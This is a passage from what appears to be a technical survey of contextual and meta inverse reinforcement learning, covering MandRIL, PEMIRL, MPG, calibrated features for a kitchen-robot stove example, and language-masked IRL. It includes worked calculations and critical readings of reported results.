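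Belogolovsky and colleagues drew training contexts at random from all such mixtures and tested on 80 new ones. All their methods eventually performed about as well as the expert. The subgradient method needed fewer demonstrations than the ellipsoid method, partly because it could reuse old demonstrations, while the ellipsoid method used each one once. However, the ellipsoid method has the better theoretical bound when the expert supplies exact feature expectations.

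On a small grid, they also compared their approach with ordinary IRL, which treated each pair of state and context as a separate state. The running time of ordinary IRL grew with the number of contexts, whereas theirs did not. The advantage there is in computation, because ordinary IRL can share evidence across contexts just as well once the features include the products of context and state.

The medical experiments used hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In a simulator built from such records, the contextual reward learned from a few patients also worked for new ones. Behavioural cloning, which copies actions without inferring a reward, matched the training actions almost perfectly but did poorly on new patients until it had much more data. The inferred rewards often led to actions that differed from the expert's but were nearly as good.

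Nobody knows the true reward in the real records, so the test was how often each method predicted the doctor's dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The data covered 14,591 patients, 60% of whom were used for training. The context was seven facts about each patient, including age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator.

| Method | Correct doses on new patients |
|---|---|
| Contextual IRL, linear in the context | 45.17% |
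| Contextual IRL with a neural network | 83.74% |
| Behavioural cloning | 73.12% |

The linear version, the one the guarantees cover, did worst by far. The successful version replaced cᵀW with a large neural network, for which the loss may not be convex. Belogolovsky and colleagues take the result as evidence that doctors adapt treatment to the patient. But every method in the table received the context, including the cloning network, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The researchers also defined the states partly so that doctors would act consistently within each one, which makes doses easier to predict. The experiment does show that a learner can manage with one record per patient when it has about 8,750 patients to learn from.

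### A starting point learned from other tasks

Meta-learning trains a learner on many tasks so that it learns the next one faster. In IRL, this means nobody has to describe the context in numbers, because the learner can infer what has changed from a demonstration of the new task.

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a good starting point for a neural network that computes rewards from images. Their method, MandRIL, repeats four steps:

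1. Pick a training task and split its demonstrations into two groups.
2. Start from the network weights θ and take one or a few steps that make the first group more probable under the maximum-entropy model.
3. Measure how improbable the second group is under the adapted weights.
4. Change θ so that the same procedure would have given a better score in step 3.

With one adaptation step of size α, the objective is to choose θ to minimise

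Σ_T L_T^test(θ − α∇L_T^train(θ)),

where the sum runs over the training tasks T, and L is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations. A θ that performs well on average isn't necessarily the best one here, since the score only counts performance after adaptation. Computing these changes requires solving for the best noisy policy over and over in every training task, so the learner needs a model of each task's environment.

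The first test was SpriteWorld, a grid with images of units from the game StarCraft. In each task, one unit was the goal, two others were obstacles, and crossing dirt was penalised less than crossing grass. The learner saw demonstrations in one layout and had to reach the goal after the objects moved, so memorising the route would fail. After training on 1,000 tasks, MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, while a network trained from scratch needed 20 or more to match it.

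In the second test, an agent in simulated houses had to find an object or carry it to another place. MandRIL trained on 1,004 tasks and then received five demonstrations of each new one. Xu and colleagues report these success rates:

| Method and setting | Carrying | Finding | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, familiar houses | 42.4% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| MandRIL, familiar houses | 52.3% | 90.7% | 77.3% |
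| From scratch, new houses | 48.1% | 89.9% | 76.5% |
| MandRIL, new houses | 56.3% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

Most of the benefit is in carrying, the harder task. However, MandRIL's overall rates are inconsistent with its separate rates for finding and carrying. The results for learning from scratch imply that about half the tasks in familiar houses and two thirds in new houses were finding tasks, so MandRIL's overall rates should be about 72% and 80%. If the separate rates are right, its lead is about 6 points in familiar houses and 3 in new ones, roughly half the lead calculated from the reported overall rates.

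Without adaptation, MandRIL's starting point succeeded in 20.7% of tasks in familiar houses, so the five demonstrations were essential. Ordinary pre-training, which fits a single reward to all the training tasks, reached 60.8% after adaptation. This was worse than starting from scratch, so data from other tasks can reduce success when used badly.

### A context inferred from one demonstration

MandRIL requires training demonstrations sorted by task. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) removes this requirement with PEMIRL, a method that learns three networks together from unsorted demonstrations. An inference network q(m | τ) infers a hidden context m from a demonstration τ, a reward network f(s, a, m) scores actions given that context, and a policy π(a | s, m) is trained on those scores. From one demonstration of a new task, PEMIRL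 infers m, which immediately gives it a reward function for that task.

Nothing so far makes the reward network use m. It could ignore the context and learn one average reward for everything. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues added the mutual information between the context and the behaviour that the reward produces:

I(m; τ) = E[log p(m | τ) − log p(m)].

This measures how much a run reveals about its context. If there are two equally likely goals and the agent behaves the same way for both, the mutual information is 0. If every run reveals its goal, it is log 2, or about 0.69. Since the learner doesn't know the exact p(m | τ), it uses the inference network in its place. The full objective is to maximise

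−E[KL(p_person(τ | m) ‖ p_f(τ | m))] + E[log q(m | τ)].

The KL term measures how much the behaviour predicted by the reward differs from the demonstrations, and is zero only if the two match. The last term is high when the inference network can recover m from runs that the policy generated using m. Yu and colleagues multiplied this last term by 0.1 in their experiments.

They estimate the KL part by training two networks against each other. A classifier built from the reward network learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's runs, and the policy learns to make its runs harder to distinguish from the demonstrations. The reward also has a separate term, γh(s′, m) − h(s, m), where s′ is the next state. This term accounts for the value-function ambiguity described earlier.

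Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on a maze, a simulated four-legged ant and two robot arms that push or sweep objects. The maze and the arms each had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks with new goals. With one demonstration per test task, PEMIRL did about as well as methods that imitate the demonstrator directly. In the maze, where scores closer to zero are better, it scored −7.37, compared with −6.68 for the best imitation method and −5.21 for the expert.

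The learned reward was more useful when the environment changed after the demonstration. In one test the barrier in the maze moved to the other side, and in another the ant lost the use of two legs. The agents with a learned reward then practised in the changed environment.

| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Learned reward without a context | −29.07 | −76.21 |
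| PEMIRL's learned reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

The imitator kept heading for the side where the opening used to be. PEMIRL's reward described the goal, so the agent could find another route to it. In separate runs on the changed maze, removing the mutual-information term lowered PEMIRL's score from −14.13 to −39.24, which supports the concern that the reward would ignore the context without that term.

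Besides the single demonstration, PEMIRL needed about 32 million simulated steps to train on the maze tasks and another 5.4 million to learn a policy for the moved barrier. The ant experiment had only two tasks, walking forwards and backwards, so its results show that the method can tell two known contexts apart, but not that it can handle a new one.

SMILe (Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) belongs to the same family. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes both SMILe and PEMIRL as conditioning the reward and policy on a hidden task variable and maximising the mutual information between that variable and the agent's behaviour.

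### A classifier and a distance to familiar states

MandRIL and PEMIRL both need access to the environments of their training tasks, either through a model or by practising in them. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) point out that a robotics team may have recordings from many differently furnished homes but no way to recreate those homes. Their method uses recordings of other tasks and practises only in the environment of the new task. Its reward has two parts.

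One part is a classifier, d(τ, s, a), that estimates the probability that action a in state s is skilled behaviour for the task shown in demonstration τ. Its loss, which training makes as low as possible, is

L = E_same[log(1 − d)] + E_different[log d] + E_agent[log d].

The first average covers pairs in which the demonstration and the action come from the same task. The second covers pairs from different tasks, and the third covers actions by the agent being trained. Lowering the loss moves d towards 1 for the first group and towards 0 for the other two. The usual classification loss averages −log d and −log(1 − d) instead, but it pushes d in the same directions. By comparing many tasks, the classifier can learn, for instance, that a gripper should close round a handle, even if the new task's few demonstrations show the handle in only two places.

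A classifier gives little guidance to an agent that has wandered far from anything skilled, because every nearby action gets a score close to zero. The second part of the reward therefore estimates the distance p(s) from a state to the nearest expert state, measured in steps. Training maximises

E[p(s) − α·max(0, p(s) − p(s′) − ζ)] − β·E_expert[|p(s)|],

where s and s′ are consecutive states in the agent's runs. The first term pushes all distances up. The α term penalises a distance that exceeds the next state's by more than ζ, the cost of one step, and the β term holds expert states at zero. Together they work like a chain of fixed-length links that someone pulls tight. If the shortest known route from a state to an expert state takes three steps, p can be at most about 3ζ. Liu and Zhang set ζ = 0.001, α = 100 and β = 5. They also count states in the agent's runs as expert states if the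 classifier is confident enough about them.

The combined reward is

R = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)], with λ = 100.

A step towards the expert states thus earns about 0.1, while the classifier gives at most 1. If p stayed fixed, the sum of the distance rewards over a run would depend only on the distances at its start and end. The distance reward therefore mainly guides the agent towards the expert states, and most of the information about what the person wants is in the classifier.

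The tests covered nine simulated tasks, including navigating a maze, stacking blocks and operating doors, drawers and levers. There were 2 demonstrations of the new task for the maze, 25 for stacking and between 2 and 25 for the rest. Other tasks supplied much more data, with 200 demonstrations of each. The maze and stacking tests used three other tasks, and the rest used ten.

The method succeeded in 81.2% of attempts on average, 24.7 percentage points above the strongest competitor, even though Liu and Zhang picked that competitor separately for each task. The advantage varied a lot between tasks. In the maze, a competing method that also estimates progress towards a goal did slightly better, at 96.0% against 94.1%. In the door-locking task, the method succeeded in 57.6% of attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of ±31.8 points, which includes the best competitor's 52.0%.

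PEMIRL averaged 11.0% in this comparison. Liu and Zhang attribute the low figure to PEMIRL having to practise on every training task within a fixed budget. The result shows that PEMIRL is inefficient when only one new task matters, but not how well it would perform with more training or when there are many new tasks to learn.

When Liu and Zhang removed parts of the method, they found that the classifier and the distance worked better together than either did alone. Without the other tasks' demonstrations, performance in most environments fell to about the level of the distance alone, so most of the classifier's benefit comes from that data. Increasing the number of other tasks from two to four improved performance on stacking, but going from four to eight added little. Adding tasks made almost no difference on lever pulling.

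This method's learned reward is less reusable than PEMIRL's. Liu and Zhang say the finished reward can't train a new policy from scratch, because the classifier, the distance and the policy develop together. The reward is more a training aid for one agent than a description of what the person wants.

### What each method needs

MPG is Liu and Zhang's name for their method.

| Method | Observed context | Demonstrations from other contexts or tasks | Access to other environments | Demonstrations of the new case |
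|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual IRL | Yes, as numbers | As few as one per context, but many contexts | No, but a model of how actions work in each context | None |
| MandRIL | No, but demonstrations come sorted by task | About 1,000 tasks | Yes | 5 in the house tests |
| PEMIRL | No | 100 tasks in most tests, unsorted | Yes | 1 |
| MPG | No, but demonstrations come sorted by task | 200 for each of 3 to 10 tasks | No | 2 to 25 |

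Someone with only five demonstrations and no related data can't use any of these methods as intended. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) describes calibrated features, which don't need a set of training tasks.

All four methods also hold the reward function fixed within an episode. Contextual IRL treats c as constant, MandRIL adapts one set of weights to each task, PEMIRL infers one m from a whole demonstration, and MPG learns a reward for a single task. Like the fixed reward in the earlier ten-day example, the rewards they learn can't represent a preference that changes partway through an episode unless the state records the cause. When it doesn't, the reward itself has to be able to switch within an episode, as in models of mice exploring a labyrinth.

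### When the new context lies outside the training range

In most of these tests, the "unseen" cases are new examples of a familiar kind. The 80 driving contexts came from the same set of mixtures as the training contexts, and PEMIRL's new goals came from the same distribution as its training goals. A calculation with the stove shows what can happen when a context falls outside the training range.

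Suppose every demonstration takes place with the stove at 20% heat or less. The person always takes the short path, because the detour becomes worthwhile only above 30%. The matrix with (0, 0.3) in both rows and the true matrix both fit these demonstrations with zero loss. A learner that chooses the first matrix sends the robot straight over a fully hot stove, where the short path is worth 0.7 less than the detour. More demonstrations at 20% heat or less would not help, because both matrices would fit those too.

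A learner that knows the true matrix can still lose value if it reuses policies to save computation. Belogolovsky and colleagues bound this loss when the context affects only the reward. It is at most 2φ_max/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between corresponding entries of the new context and the nearest known one, where φ_max depends on the size of the rewards. For a single choice between the two paths, φ_max is 1 and γ is 0. Going from 20% heat to full heat changes each entry of c by 0.8, so the bound is 1.6. The two paths differ by only 0.7 at full heat, so the bound does not rule out choosing the worse one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known, *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) likewise notes that policies trained with deep learning tend to overfit to their training contexts.

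Meta-learning has the advantage of using a demonstration from the new context, but its estimate is still pulled towards the rewards in the training tasks. Xu and colleagues liken taking a few steps from a learned starting point to using a Gaussian prior centred there, though the two are exactly equivalent only for simple models. Suppose the weight on distance from the stove averages 0.5 across the training tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each demonstration gives an estimate of the new person's weight with a standard error of 0.5. If that person's weight is 0.6, the prior reduces the typical error after one demonstration from 0.5 to about 0.1.

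For a new parent whose weight is 3, the same prior is a handicap:

| Demonstrations from the new parent | Average learned weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 1.61 |
| 25 | 2.50 |

Without the prior, the estimate would be noisier, but it would average 3 from the first demonstration onward. The more closely the training tasks agree, the more demonstrations it takes to outweigh the prior.

Some evidence suggests that performance drops less when new tasks differ only moderately from the training tasks. MandRIL still outperformed competing methods in SpriteWorld when the objects were absent from its training tasks, and it outperformed them by a smaller margin in new houses. However, the new objects still served as goals and obstacles, as in training, and the new houses contained familiar kinds of object. MPG's target tasks were also new, but its training demonstrations have to come from the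 same kind of environment and the same robot. None of these experiments included a person who values something that no one in the training data valued.

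## A kitchen robot taught how context changes the importance of features

A robot can learn the effects of context without data from other tasks by asking the person directly. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, who introduced the example of the robot arm and the stove, developed a method that asks short questions about one feature at a time. The answers teach the robot how heat changes the importance of distance from the stove, and a few further questions show how the person weighs that distance against other things. The detailed results come from the paper's June 2025 version. The abstract of the revision for a 2026 conference on human-robot interaction, *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*, gives the same main figures.

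### Importance and preference

When a stove heats up, people start wanting the robot arm to keep away from it. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues argue that heat usually changes only how much distance from the stove matters for safety, not how much people value safety relative to speed. They cite a hypothesis from cognitive science that people construct value in layers, combining features whose importance shifts with context.

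Their reward therefore has two layers:

R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + … + θₘφ′ₘ(s).

Each φ′ᵢ is a calibrated feature, a small neural network that takes an ordinary feature φᵢ(s) and the whole state s, and returns a number from 0 to 1. The weights θ represent the person's trade-offs and don't depend on context. When the stove is off, the calibrated stove distance should have the same value everywhere, so it can't affect the choice of path. When the stove is hot, the value should be low near the stove and high far from it.

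This method differs from the contextual IRL of Belogolovsky and colleagues in two ways. First, the network has to learn from the answers which parts of the state are the context, so nobody has to specify them. It has to learn, for example, that heat matters and the angle of the gripper doesn't. Second, the effect of context can take forms other than a product or a sum. For example, a calibrated feature can represent that closeness to a laptop matters only when a cup is full and the floor is wet, provided the state records both.

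### From a stove question to a reward

In a contextual feature query, the robot shows the person two states and asks in which one it better respects a particular feature. The person picks the first state (recorded as y = 1), picks the second (y = 0), or says they are equal (y = 0.5). The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability P that the person picks the first state, using the calibrated feature in place of the reward.

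The loss for one answer is −y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P). To train the network, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues multiply the loss for each "equal" answer by λ = 10, then average the losses over all answers.

Suppose that the network initially just copies the distance, and consider three states with invented numbers:

| State | Stove | Distance φ | φ′ before training | φ′ after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
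| A | High | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | Off | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | Off | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The robot first asks about A and B, and the person answers that B respects the stove distance better. Before training, A and B both have the value 0.2, so the model gives this answer a 50% probability and the loss is 0.693. After training, the values differ by 0.8, the probability is 69%, and the loss is 0.371.

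Next the robot asks about B and C, and the person answers that they are equal, since distance from a cold stove is unimportant. Before training, the model gives C a 69% chance of being chosen over B, and the loss is 0.771. After training, it gives each a 50% chance, and the loss is 0.693, the lowest possible for an "equal" answer. The loss falls by only 0.078, compared with 0.322 for the first question, which helps explain why the loss for "equal" answers is multiplied by 10. With this weighting, the average loss over both answers falls from 4.20 to 3.65, and most of the fall comes from the "equal" answer.

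The robot still has no information about being far from a hot stove. If the person says that this state, D, is better than A and equal to C, its value should also be about 0.9.

The second stage freezes the calibrated features and learns the weights θ. The robot shows the person two states, asks which one they prefer overall, and fits θ to the answers using the Bradley-Terry model with reward R. In the earlier example, the detour's extra travel lowers its reward by 0.3 relative to the short path. Moving away from the stove raises φ′ by 0.8 when the stove is on high and leaves it unchanged when the stove is off. The detour's reward minus the short path's is therefore 0.8θ − 0.3 when the stove is on high and −0.3 when it is off. If the person prefers the detour when the stove is on high, θ must be above 0.375, and with any such θ the robot still correctly takes the short path when the stove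 is off. If a later task is urgent enough for the person to accept some heat, only θ has to change.

### Three simulated tabletop tasks

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that carries things across a table:

| Task | Features | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Distance from stove, distance from laptop, height above table | Stove heat, weight of block |
| Cup | Distance from stove, distance from laptop, angle of cup | Stove heat, fullness of cup |
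| Utensil | Distance from stove, distance from person, pointing at person | Stove heat, sharpness of utensil |

A state consists of 23 numbers. Three give the position of the arm's hand, nine give its orientation, nine give the positions of the laptop, stove and person, and two describe the context.

Programs answered the questions in place of people, using calibrated features that the researchers had written by hand. The true calibrated stove distance is 1 whenever the heat c is exactly zero. At any higher heat it is

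(φ + 1)² + 2(c − 1)² − 3,

cut off below 0 and above 1. This gives the following values:

| Heat | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

The simulated teachers were quite consistent. They picked the better of two states 88% of the time when the states differed by 0.1 in a calibrated feature, and almost always when the difference was 0.3. They called two states equal if the difference was 0.01 or less.

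The competing method, JointPref, trains one network on several rewards at once so that it learns a shared description of the state. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tried it with 10, 25 and 50 training rewards, and also tried a single-reward version. They did not run PEMIRL or MandRIL, citing earlier evidence that training on several tasks and then fine-tuning works at least as well as meta-learning. They also left out simpler alternatives, such as a Gaussian process or a weighted sum that includes products of features and state variables.

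In one experiment, context affected a single feature and every method had 100 questions for pre-training. In another, it affected all three features and every method had 300, which the new method split evenly between the features. Each method then had to learn ten new rewards from a few overall comparisons each. Accuracy is the share of pairs of new states that the learned reward put in the right order. These are the results for the stove feature alone and for all three features:

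| Task and affected features | Calibrated, 5 comparisons | Best JointPref, 5 | Calibrated, 10 comparisons | Best JointPref, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, stove distance | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block, all | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup, stove distance | 74.7% | 65.3% | 81.3% | 69.2% |
| Cup, all | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil, stove distance | 85.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 78.3% |
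| Utensil, all | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

The "up to 15%" in the abstract is the 14.9-point difference in the first row. With five comparisons, the average lead is about 12 points when context affects one feature and about 7 when it affects all three. Part of the larger lead comes from extra information, because Forsey-Smerek and colleagues specify which feature depends on context. Their method can therefore use all 100 questions on that feature and leave the other two unchanged. JointPref has to learn which feature it is, and with 50 training rewards it has only two questions for each reward.

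The abstract also claims that the method needs a tenth as many preference queries as competing methods to reach the same accuracy. In every setting, five comparisons with calibrated features beat ten with the best version of JointPref. However, the tenfold reduction applies only to the second stage, since both methods use the same number of questions in the first. Suppose each method uses 100 pre-training questions, and a new reward then takes 10 comparisons with calibrated features and 100 with JointPref. The totals are 110 and 200 for one reward, and 200 and 1,100 for ten, so the reduction approaches tenfold only when someone reuses the features for many tasks.

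### How much the accuracy figures show

The simulated people have exactly the kind of reward that the method assumes, a weighted sum of calibrated features with weights that ignore context. They also answer according to the same Bradley-Terry model that the learner uses, though more consistently. The simulations therefore show that the two-layer structure saves data when people's rewards have that structure, but not how often real people's rewards do.

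Scoring the rewards on random pairs of states is also a problem because the two states usually differ in stove heat and everything else about the context. A robot arm chooses between paths in the kitchen it is in, so it never has to compare a hot kitchen with a cold one.

An accuracy of 80% on mixed pairs could go with a much lower or higher accuracy on the choices that a robot faces. For example, if the calibrated stove distance is 1 minus the product of heat and closeness, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a learner that ignores distance and always prefers the state with the cooler stove puts 75% of random pairs in the right order. But it can't guide the arm, because every path in a given kitchen has the same heat. The test rewards combine several features, so the 75% figure doesn't carry over to them directly.

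The scores include almost no cases where the stove is off, because the simulations draw heat from the whole range between 0 and 1. The true stove feature changes abruptly at zero heat. Directly above the stove, it is 1 when the stove is off and 0 at the slightest warmth. A smooth network that has seen only warm stoves will tend to treat one that is off as barely warm. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that the learned features failed to make distance irrelevant when the stove was off or the cup was empty, and they attribute this to random sampling that misses important regions. The failure did not appear when they later used eight evenly spaced heat settings, including off.

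"Equal" answers don't help much here either. If distances and heats were both spread evenly, about 30% of random stove questions would be ties under the true function. In nearly all of those ties, the arm would be too close to a warm stove both times. The network would learn from them that all such positions are equally bad, but would learn nothing about a cold stove.

The laptop, stove and person also stay in the same places throughout the experiments. A network could therefore learn to avoid the stove's location on the table, rather than the stove itself, and score just as well. A designer could resolve this ambiguity by moving the objects between questions.

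Comparisons mostly reveal how positions rank on a feature and little about how far apart they are, which causes a subtler error when the second stage adds the features together. Suppose moving away from a warm stove raises the calibrated feature by 0.2 but the learned one by 0.5. Both features rank the positions correctly, but with θ = 1 and a travel penalty of 0.3, the learned feature makes the robot take a detour that the person doesn't want, because the gain of 0.5 exceeds the penalty.

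A test of the robot's behaviour would catch such errors, but Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did not plan movements with their learned rewards. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, where people give reasons for their choices, Hwang et al. (2026) report gains in both reward accuracy and the behaviour of trained policies.

### Twelve people teach their own preferences

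The researchers tested whether people can answer the questions. Twelve participants, aged 22 to 65, practised with 50 questions about a cup and a laptop. They then answered 100 questions about how stove heat should affect the hand's distance from the stove, and 100 about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. The researchers expected each set of 100 to take eight to ten minutes.

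For each feature, participants inspected four unlabelled models on a screen. One was the original feature and the others were calibrated features trained on the first 25, the first 50 or all 100 answers. They rated how well each matched their preference on a scale from 4 to 28 and ranked the models from 1 (best) to 4. The averages were:

| Answers used | Rating, stove | Rating, person | Rating, both | Rank, both |
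|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.67 | 10.92 | 12.29 | 3.29 |
| 25 | 18.25 | 20.50 | 19.38 | 2.92 |
| 50 | 22.58 | 22.00 | 22.29 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 22.58 | 22.83 | 22.71 | 1.79 |

All three calibrated versions got significantly higher ratings than the original feature, and 50 answers led to significantly higher ratings than 25. Going from 50 to 100 answers didn't change the rating for stove distance and raised the other rating by less than a point. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a small improvement. At the same pace, answering 50 questions for each of three features would take about 12 to 15 minutes, which seems reasonable for a robot that someone will use for years.

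The original feature was easy to beat because it ignores context, and the survey questions were about whether the learned relationship responded to the participant's input and suited different contexts. The researchers also told participants which context to think about and left out an irrelevant laptop. In an ordinary kitchen, people would have to notice for themselves that heat is relevant. Because the study tested only the calibrated features, it provides no evidence about the second stage or the tenfold saving.

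Before answering any questions, the twelve participants wrote down what they wanted. For distance from the person, six wanted sharper utensils to be farther away. Two others added that spoons and spatulas are equally sharp, and the remaining four each had their own version. One of these four wanted a knife very far away, a fork at half an arm's length and a spoon no closer than a hand's length. For the stove, seven wanted the distance to increase with heat. Another participant wanted the same except when the robot was holding a spatula, and one wanted a fixed circle around the stove whatever the context.

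These counts probably understate the differences between people. A single reviewer sorted the answers and grouped the vague ones together, so people who all wrote "the hotter, the farther" may have had different distances in mind. A robot could start from the common pattern, but it would still need some answers from its own user.

### Why a switch is sometimes too simple

Several of these answers describe a gradual effect. According to Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) instead treats context as a binary switch that determines which features are relevant to the task.

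With only the short path and the full detour, a switch is enough. If the person wants the detour above 30% heat, a robot that ignores distance below 30% and counts it fully above makes every choice correctly. The difference appears when there is a third path in between. Say that it goes half as far from the stove as the detour and costs 0.1 in travel instead of 0.3, and that distance is worth h at heat h:

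| Path | Distance | Travel cost | Reward at heat h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5h − 0.1 |
| Detour | 1 | 0.3 | h − 0.3 |

The person now wants the short path below 20% heat, the middle path from 20% to 40%, and the detour above 40%. A switch allows only two weights on distance, zero and some fixed number, so the robot can learn at most two of the three behaviours. But a switch would be enough for the participant who wanted the arm at least half a countertop away whenever the stove was on, and the robot would have less to learn.

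### When the trade-off itself changes

It is partly a matter of description whether heat changes the importance of distance or the person's concern for safety. A choice between paths depends only on θ times the change in φ′, so a weight of 1 with a change of 0.8 leads to the same choices as a weight of 2 with a change of 0.4. Behaviour in one task can't distinguish the two, so the method separates them by asking different questions and scaling each feature from 0 to 1.

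If importance and preference are separate, calibrated features learned once should fit several tasks that the same person does with different priorities. In the simulations this is true by construction. Testing it with people would require teaching a robot the effect of heat, then having it learn both a careful and a hurried version of the task with the same calibrated features.

The separation could also fail if a pan catches fire and the person wants the arm to reach it by the shortest route, even over a hot burner. With θ = 1, the calibrated features from the earlier example favour the detour by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. In the emergency, the person minds the extra travel at 1.0 instead of 0.3, so the detour should score 0.2 lower than the direct route. But the stove is as hot as before, so if the robot asks whether it is respecting the stove distance, the person would truthfully give the same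 answer as before the fire. The robot therefore can't learn of the change from its questions about the stove, and it still takes the detour.

The two-layer reward can represent this case if travel also has a calibrated feature, so that a long route counts for more during a fire. But someone has to realise in advance that the importance of speed depends on context and ask about it. Otherwise the robot has to learn new weights for the emergency, which means learning a separate reward for each context, as the method was meant to avoid.

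Context can even reverse the direction of a feature's effect. A person might want the hand close to a warm stove to keep a plate from cooling, but away from a hot one. A neural network can represent a feature that rises in one context and falls in another. The question participants answer is harder to adapt, because "respecting" the stove distance suggests that farther is always better, and they might answer it inconsistently. In the relationships that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated, context changes how strongly a feature matters and where it stops mattering, but doesn't reverse its effect. Some simulated rewards have negative weights, so a simulated person may prefer the hand near a hot stove, but that person has the same preference at every heat above zero.

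### Supplying the features, and using demonstrations

The method also assumes that the robot already has a list of features that people can understand, such as distance from the stove. Calibration can correct some defects in these features. In the experiments, for example, the stove distance is horizontal, so a hand far above the burner counts the same as one touching it. Because the network also receives the hand's height, a person's answers could teach it that height matters. But if the person cares about noise and the state doesn't record it, the method can't learn that preference, however many questions the person answers.

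Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues developed a way for people to teach a robot a missing feature. The person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. In their cup-and-laptop example above, this could mean moving it from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance. The feature's value should fall steadily along this movement, which they call a feature trace. A trace of 20 recorded states gives 190 pairs to compare, and the earlier state in each pair should have the higher value. The learner also treats all traces as starting at the same value and ending at the same lower value.

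That is far more data than one answer to a contextual feature query. But the stove's heat normally stays the same while someone moves the arm, so the robot can learn from one trace what closeness to the stove means, but not how the importance of closeness changes with heat. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest using traces as inspiration for collecting denser data within important contexts. A person could give one trace with the stove off and another with it on high, and the robot could then ask questions to link the two.

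People can also direct a learner's attention to features by saying which ones they prefer. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues), people do this as well as compare examples, and the learner reaches an accurate reward with fewer comparisons than from labels on whole examples alone. A robot can also get candidate features without a person teaching each one. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues cite *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) as a way to generate features as code with a language model.

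All the evidence for calibrated features comes from comparisons. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues say that the second stage could use demonstrations instead, but they didn't test this. The reward is linear in the calibrated features, so the maximum-entropy rule from Ziebart and colleagues applies unchanged. In the tabletop tasks, the robot would have only three weights left to learn. Bobu and colleagues likewise argue that a robot already taught the feature "distance to a laptop" could quickly tell what a person wants from a single demonstration.

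The demonstration would have to come from an informative context, though. Beside a cold stove, the calibrated stove distance is the same on every path, so a demonstration there provides no evidence about its weight. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses the general problem that demonstrations often leave important features underspecified, because people underemphasise them or the training situations don't cover them. It proposes correcting the resulting rewards through targeted explanations. A robot with good calibrated features could recognise the cold-stove case before any demonstration and ask the person to turn the stove on first.

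## Using language to say which parts of a demonstration matter

A person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee can also give an instruction, such as "stay away from my laptop". The demonstration shows how to do the task, and the instruction narrows down which details matter. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the instruction into a list of the measurements the reward should depend on, so nobody has to design features or answer questions about them one at a time.

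### Two rewards that fit every demonstration

Suppose a robot arm has to cross a table at a point x, which ranges from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. In every demonstration, a laptop is at 0, a person sits at 1, and the arm crosses near the right edge. The reward could be distance from the laptop, x, or closeness to the person, −(1 − x) = x − 1. These rewards differ by 1 wherever the arm crosses, so no number of demonstrations with this layout can show which one is correct.

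In a new room, the laptop is at 0.8 and the person is still at 1. The first reward sends the arm to the left edge, 0.8 from the laptop, while the second sends it to the right edge, 0.2 away.

In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm carries a mug across a table with a laptop on it and a person beside it. The state consists of 19 numbers: three for the hand's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height.

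### From an instruction to a mask

The method has four steps:

1. Record a demonstration τ and an instruction ℓ.
2. Give a language model (GPT-4o) the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers. It marks each number 1 if it is relevant and 0 if it isn't. This list is the mask, m.
3. Feed the state and the instruction into a reward network, r(s | ℓ). The instruction scales and shifts each number in the state, so the same state can have different rewards under different instructions.
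4. Train the network to make the demonstrations probable, with a penalty if its reward changes when a number marked 0 changes.

The loss, which training makes as low as possible, is

J = −Σ log p(τ | ℓ) + λ · E[ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)| ].

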